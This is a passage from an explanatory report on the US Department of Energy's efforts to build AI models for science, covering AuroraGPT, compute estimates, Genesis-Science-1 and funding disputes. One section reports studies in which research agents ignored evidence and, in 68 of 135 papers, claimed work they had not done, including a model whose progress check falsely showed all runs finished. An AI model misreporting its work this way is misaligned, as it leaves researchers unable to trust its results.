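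So his figures are consistent with each other, at least if the goal is more papers. But he counts about 30,000 of those 40,000 people as experimentalists, and he had left experimental papers out of the test. The replications are therefore evidence about the part of science AI was already likely to accelerate, and very little evidence about the slow steps.

### Whether agents can do new research

An agent doing new research has no published answer to check against, so it has to take its own evidence seriously. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. One task was to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding chemicals and watching for colours and solids. Other tasks were more routine, such as setting up a molecular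 simulation.

Ríos-García and colleagues then examined a sample of the step-by-step records, or traces, to see how the agents had reasoned. The sample contained 619 traces, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of the traces and made a claim without testing it in 53 percent. Only 26 percent of the traces showed an agent revising a belief because evidence contradicted it. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the traces, but its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on the 25 that they checked.

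Ignoring evidence also matters more in some tasks than in others. The agents ignored evidence at the highest rate, 82 percent, in the routine tasks, which they were best at. The rate was 60 percent in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, and even the best agents scored below 60 percent on the hardest versions of two of those three tasks. An agent can often skip a result in a routine job and still finish correctly, but in a chemical identification the skipped result may be the one that rules out its answer.

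The models in this study are now old; one was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newest came out in 2025. The choice of model affected performance much more than the software around it, so newer models might have fixed the problem. Some evidence suggests that they have the necessary ability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models update probabilities correctly in controlled tests, even over ten or more pieces of data. But they don't always use this ability. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological datasets. Claude agents noticed that something was missing, but often gave the original answer anyway and still earned 77 percent of the credit.

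The test closest to Stevens' plan came in October 2026. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of DOE laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. All the work was computational. The scientists also listed what a good follow-up had to contain, and the agents could see these conditions. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy. In 68 of them, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done.

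Some failures were hard to spot. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then used the same incomplete list to check its progress, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were finished.

The score of zero partly reflects strict marking, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. Newer models also did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed on none. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. On four of its papers, it met at least 90 percent of the scientists' conditions for success.

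For now, a DOE scientist who gives an agent a whole project has to check that the agent did the work. An agent can write a paper in a few hours, but a careful check may take a person days. In Amdahl's formula, the time spent checking counts as work that AI has not sped up.

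## What building the models would take, and what AuroraGPT built

Argonne has tried a small version of Stevens' plan. In March 2024 it started AuroraGPT, a project to train and evaluate foundation models for science on its Aurora supercomputer. The laboratories' 2023 report on AI for science had advocated the project, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview*. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*, a summary that lists Stevens as principal investigator, calls it a "pilot project" for the general-purpose scientific models called for in DOE's plans and in FASST. It is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether a national laboratory could build such models.

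Ian Foster, a computer scientist who leads the project with Stevens, laid out the plan in a set of slides titled *AuroraGPT*. The team would train language models with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and then a trillion parameters. The first models would handle text. Later ones, due by 2025 or 2026, would also handle images, equations, measurements over time and other scientific data. The team planned to use what it learned from each model to build the next.

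Eight working groups divided up the work: planning, data, training, evaluation, post-training (which turns a raw model into a usable assistant), inference (running the finished model for users), distribution and communication. In May 2024, Stevens showed the same list as an example of what a single foundation model requires, right after a slide listing Llama 3's 327 authors. AuroraGPT was a much more modest project, paid for with Argonne's internal research money, according to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025).

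### How much computing a trillion parameters needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The Trillion Parameter Consortium expected a trillion-parameter model to need about 6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It also hoped to start with about 30 trillion tokens of text and scientific data, and training on all of them would take five times as many operations (Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Generative AI for Science*). A slide by Stevens, which Foster reused, puts Aurora's speed at 22.9 exaflops for the low-precision arithmetic used in training and assumes a real training run would reach about 40 percent of that. The table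 applies those figures to both plans and to the model AuroraGPT trained.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on the whole of Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (trained) | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.5 hours |
| 1 trillion (planned) | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 45 days |
| 1 trillion (planned) | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 227 days |

So the finished model needed about 430 times less computing than the smaller of the two trillion-parameter plans.

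The times in the table assume that nothing goes wrong. The consortium's planners noted that the best models had crashed 10 to 30 times during training, and they expected one month of computing to take three or four months in practice. At that rate, the 45-day run would last about five months and the 227-day run nearly two years. Evaluating and improving the model might take another 30 percent.

The rule assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each one. If it used a tenth, the 45 days would fall to less than five. The planners had left open whether their largest model should work this way.

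### What FASST asked for

One such model might be manageable on Aurora, but Stevens wanted about ten frontier models a year. Even at 45 days each, they would occupy all of Aurora for 450 days. He therefore asked for new computers built for AI, separate from the ones scientists use for simulation, to avoid "cannibalizing" the existing facilities. He also wanted thousands of servers to run the finished models and about 2,000 full-time staff. Much of the staff's work would be engineering rather than research.

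His slides give targets for each year. In fiscal year 2026 the programme would have six AI hubs, three foundation models for particular fields, ten working applications, 1,000 users and 20 AI exaflops of computing. By 2030 it would have 12 hubs, 12 models, 60 applications and 1,000 AI exaflops of computing, which would draw about 100 megawatts. A machine that size, at the same 40 percent efficiency, could finish the 45-day run in about 25 hours.

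By the end of fiscal year 2026 in September, DOE had met little of this in the form Stevens intended. Aurora alone provides about 20 AI exaflops, but it's one of the shared machines he wanted to protect. DOE was funding many Genesis projects, but these were not necessarily working applications. DOE laboratories had trained many small scientific models. Genesis-Science-1, the first large one announced under Genesis' open-model programme, was still in development, and a company was training it.

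Congress never funded the plan, so these misses don't show that it was technically impossible. The 2,000 staff alone would cost $500 million a year at $250,000 each, which is probably an underestimate. That is more than the $467.8 million the Senate's draft would allow for all Genesis-related work in DOE.

### What AuroraGPT produced

AuroraGPT's main model has 7 billion parameters. The team took the design of Llama 3, changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's processors, and trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. The team found and fixed instabilities over many long runs, according to a case study by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The developers also cut the time the software needed to index the data before each run from about an hour to two minutes.

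This was useful practice, but the model was small even for its time. Meta had trained the smallest version of Llama 3, which is about the same size, on more than seven times as many tokens. By September 2025, Argonne's internal AI service offered about 30 models, four of them from AuroraGPT. The others included Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion, so an Argonne scientist would have had little reason to choose the 7-billion-parameter model without a special need for it.

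That reason would have to be better performance on science. One of the project's stated aims was to find out how much a model improves when full scientific papers and structured scientific data are added to the web text it is trained on. This is the most important question for Stevens' argument about specialised data. Thakur's progress report includes neither an answer nor benchmark scores for AuroraGPT's own models.

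The data tools may prove more valuable than the model. The team wanted to use about 100 million papers, many of them PDFs that software reads badly. AdaParse estimates how hard each document is to read, then picks either a program that needs little computing power or a more accurate one. LSHBloom finds duplicate documents, and Thakur reports that it is 270 percent faster than the standard method with no loss of accuracy. Anyone preparing scientific text for a model could use both tools, whether or not they train it at a DOE laboratory.

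The team also found it awkward to teach a language model from databases. It tried turning each record, such as an entry on a gene or a virus, into a short piece of prose. Filling in a fixed template produced thousands of nearly identical passages, which a model tends to memorise rather than learn from. Another language model wrote more varied passages, but it tended to leave out parts of the record unless the team told it to consider every field. A virologist and a geneticist would also want different descriptions of the same record. These problems illustrate why Stevens expected data preparation to need so much labour.

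### Evaluating other people's models

AuroraGPT also produced a method for judging AI research assistants. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) combines four kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions check what a model knows, and open questions check whether it can reason or write working code. In "lab-style" experiments, researchers take a model through a real research problem and analyse its answers in detail. "Field-style" experiments collect large numbers of scientists' ordinary conversations with models to see what the scientists ask for and where the models fail.

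The multiple-choice tests became dated quickly. For one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 4,425 astronomy questions based on 885 review articles, and the team checked 200 by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the results published in 2024. A year later Thakur described the test as probably "saturated", meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Field tests should stay useful longer because scientists can keep bringing harder problems.

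In the largest field test, on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories tried AI models on more than 2,800 of their own problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. One Brookhaven researcher used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to derive an equation for a model of interacting spins that, by his account, nobody had solved, though the AI made quite a few errors along the way.

The scientists were testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not AuroraGPT's, partly to help the two companies improve their products. Few other organisations could assemble so many specialists in a day, which supports Stevens' view that DOE can be a good judge of AI.

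### Glenn Lockwood's objections

Glenn Lockwood, who used to work at a DOE laboratory, criticised the whole approach in a public reply to DOE's 2024 request for advice on FASST (Lockwood, in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*). He had left partly because he thought DOE's supercomputing was drifting away from the rest of the technology industry, and by then he worked in AI infrastructure. That industry would benefit if DOE bought AI instead of building it, so he isn't a neutral critic, though he said he wrote only for himself.

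Lockwood complained that DOE's speakers conflated two kinds of model, proposing trillion-parameter models for science and then pointing to the success of scientific models with a few billion parameters at most, which can take only a couple of hours to train. This fairly describes Stevens' slides from May 2024, which show specialised models for molecules, materials and proteins as examples and then move on to the computing and staff needed for frontier systems. The success of small models is a good reason to build more of them, but it doesn't show that science needs one with a trillion parameters.

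He also argued that a language model tuned for one field is usually worse than a larger general one. If so, DOE could spend a lot of money on a scientific language model, only for the next commercial release to beat it. I think this is his strongest point, because commercial models have since performed in physics as he would have predicted.

His third objection was that training such a model would keep all other research off a supercomputer for months. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days to train on an exascale computer. Lockwood estimated that Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine, would need at least three to six months of uninterrupted work to do the same, and at least twice as long for a trillion parameters. By the six-operations rule, Llama 3.1 needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the consortium's smaller trillion-parameter plan. So Stevens' assumptions,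 which give 45 days on Aurora, are possible but optimistic.

Instead, Lockwood suggested that DOE use distillation, in which a large model generates training examples for a small one. Companies would supply the large models, and DOE would supply its data and its scientists' expertise. The laboratories could then train the small models on their own computers without stopping all other work on them.

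Stevens has reasonable replies to some of this. He had already asked for separate machines, so the displaced science is as much a reason to fund FASST properly as a reason to oppose it. The evidence that bigger general models do better comes mainly from text, and may not apply to raw experimental data. A commercial model that can't interpret such data can't be used to train a small model to do so. Distillation also depends on companies letting DOE use their models' output for training.

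His best reply is that DOE didn't have to choose a model before building applications. He wanted teams to start at once with open models and design the applications so that they could switch to a better model later. The work on data, tools and testing would then keep its value whoever built the best model. But this also weakens the case for a DOE frontier model, because if an application can run on any good model, DOE only needs to train one where the available models are not good enough.

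### Open models from elsewhere

By July 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. Stevens told the consortium's conference that it was "a milestone", because the founders had imagined open models for science on that scale a few years earlier (AIwire). He was also pleased with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that ran on his laptop.

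At the same conference he described a "scientific AI platform" that Argonne and its partners were sketching. Large reasoning models, running locally or in the cloud, would sit on top of simulation programs, automated laboratories, organised stores of knowledge and foundation models for particular fields. This design separates the roles of the general and specialised models, which addresses much of Lockwood's complaint about mixing them up. DOE could build the specialised parts and get the general model from somebody else.

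Open models have since stayed fairly close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may matter more for research than these estimates suggest, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse than the best closed model on FrontierPhysics.

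A national laboratory may also hesitate to rely on a Chinese model for sensitive work. DOE has looked for American suppliers. In May 2026 it agreed to partner with Reflection AI, which wants to build the leading American open-weight models and will provide models to the laboratories (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)).

### Genesis-Science-1

The closest successor to Stevens' original proposal is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE and the American company Arcee announced on 22 July 2026. It will be an open-weight language model for science in the trillion-parameter class. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing power and will do the training. DOE's scientists will choose problems, provide data and judge the results. Arcee is building on the next generation of its own Trinity models, not on AuroraGPT. In August DOE made Genesis-Science-1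 the first model in a wider programme of open models for science (Department of Energy, 2026).

The model will train in copies of real research projects, with old code, conflicting logs and simulations that stopped halfway. It will have to plan the work, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not get blanket access to DOE's systems (Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*). This training targets weaknesses that agents have shown in research, such as claiming work they haven't done, and may help more than training on additional papers would.

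But it is still far from training on DOE's hundreds of petabytes. The first contributors of text, code and structured data had to apply by 14 August and deliver by 28 August (Department of Energy (2026)). Two weeks is enough time to hand over already clean data, but not to turn decades of detector readings into tokens. DOE expects further rounds every three months. In November Darío Gil, the Mission's director, told Wilkinson that making the department's datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

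Arcee said it would release the model before the end of 2026, with a technical report and public demonstrations. There was no sign of a release by early December, so nobody outside the project can yet judge its quality. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. If Genesis-Science-1 is also a mixture of experts, training it will need far less computing than the consortium's rule suggests for a trillion parameters.

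If it succeeds, DOE will have an open model that laboratories can keep, adapt and run on their own computers, which is much of what Stevens wanted. DOE will have got the model by working with a company, though Stevens thought companies of that kind would not meet science's needs without a public programme.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Even this cheaper approach has raised the question of who pays. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for AI projects under Genesis, mostly at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne to run ModCon, the consortium Stevens directs (Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In later notes, Lockwood wrote that DOE had "recolored" this money as Genesis funding. His breakdown includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego,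 both much older than Genesis.

If relabelling a grant leaves the fusion scientists doing the work they would have done anyway, they lose nothing, but the $320 million overstates how much new money went into AI. If they have to change their research to keep the grant, or if DOE cuts another project to pay for an AI one, Genesis takes resources away from other science. Gil denies that his office is diverting funds in this way (Zhang).

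The overall budget makes the suspicion easy to understand. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported in April that the agencies leading the AI effort faced significant cuts. In July the White House's senior science adviser said total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. If AI's share grows while the total budget shrinks, other research will lose money whether or not Gil's office moves any of it directly.

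The new money is also spread widely. In October DOE gave $159 million to 12 larger Genesis projects, an average of about $13 million each (Department of Energy). One will build a simulated copy of a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and a third will develop shared AI for running particle accelerators. These projects mostly apply AI in particular fields rather than try to build the frontier models Stevens asked for.
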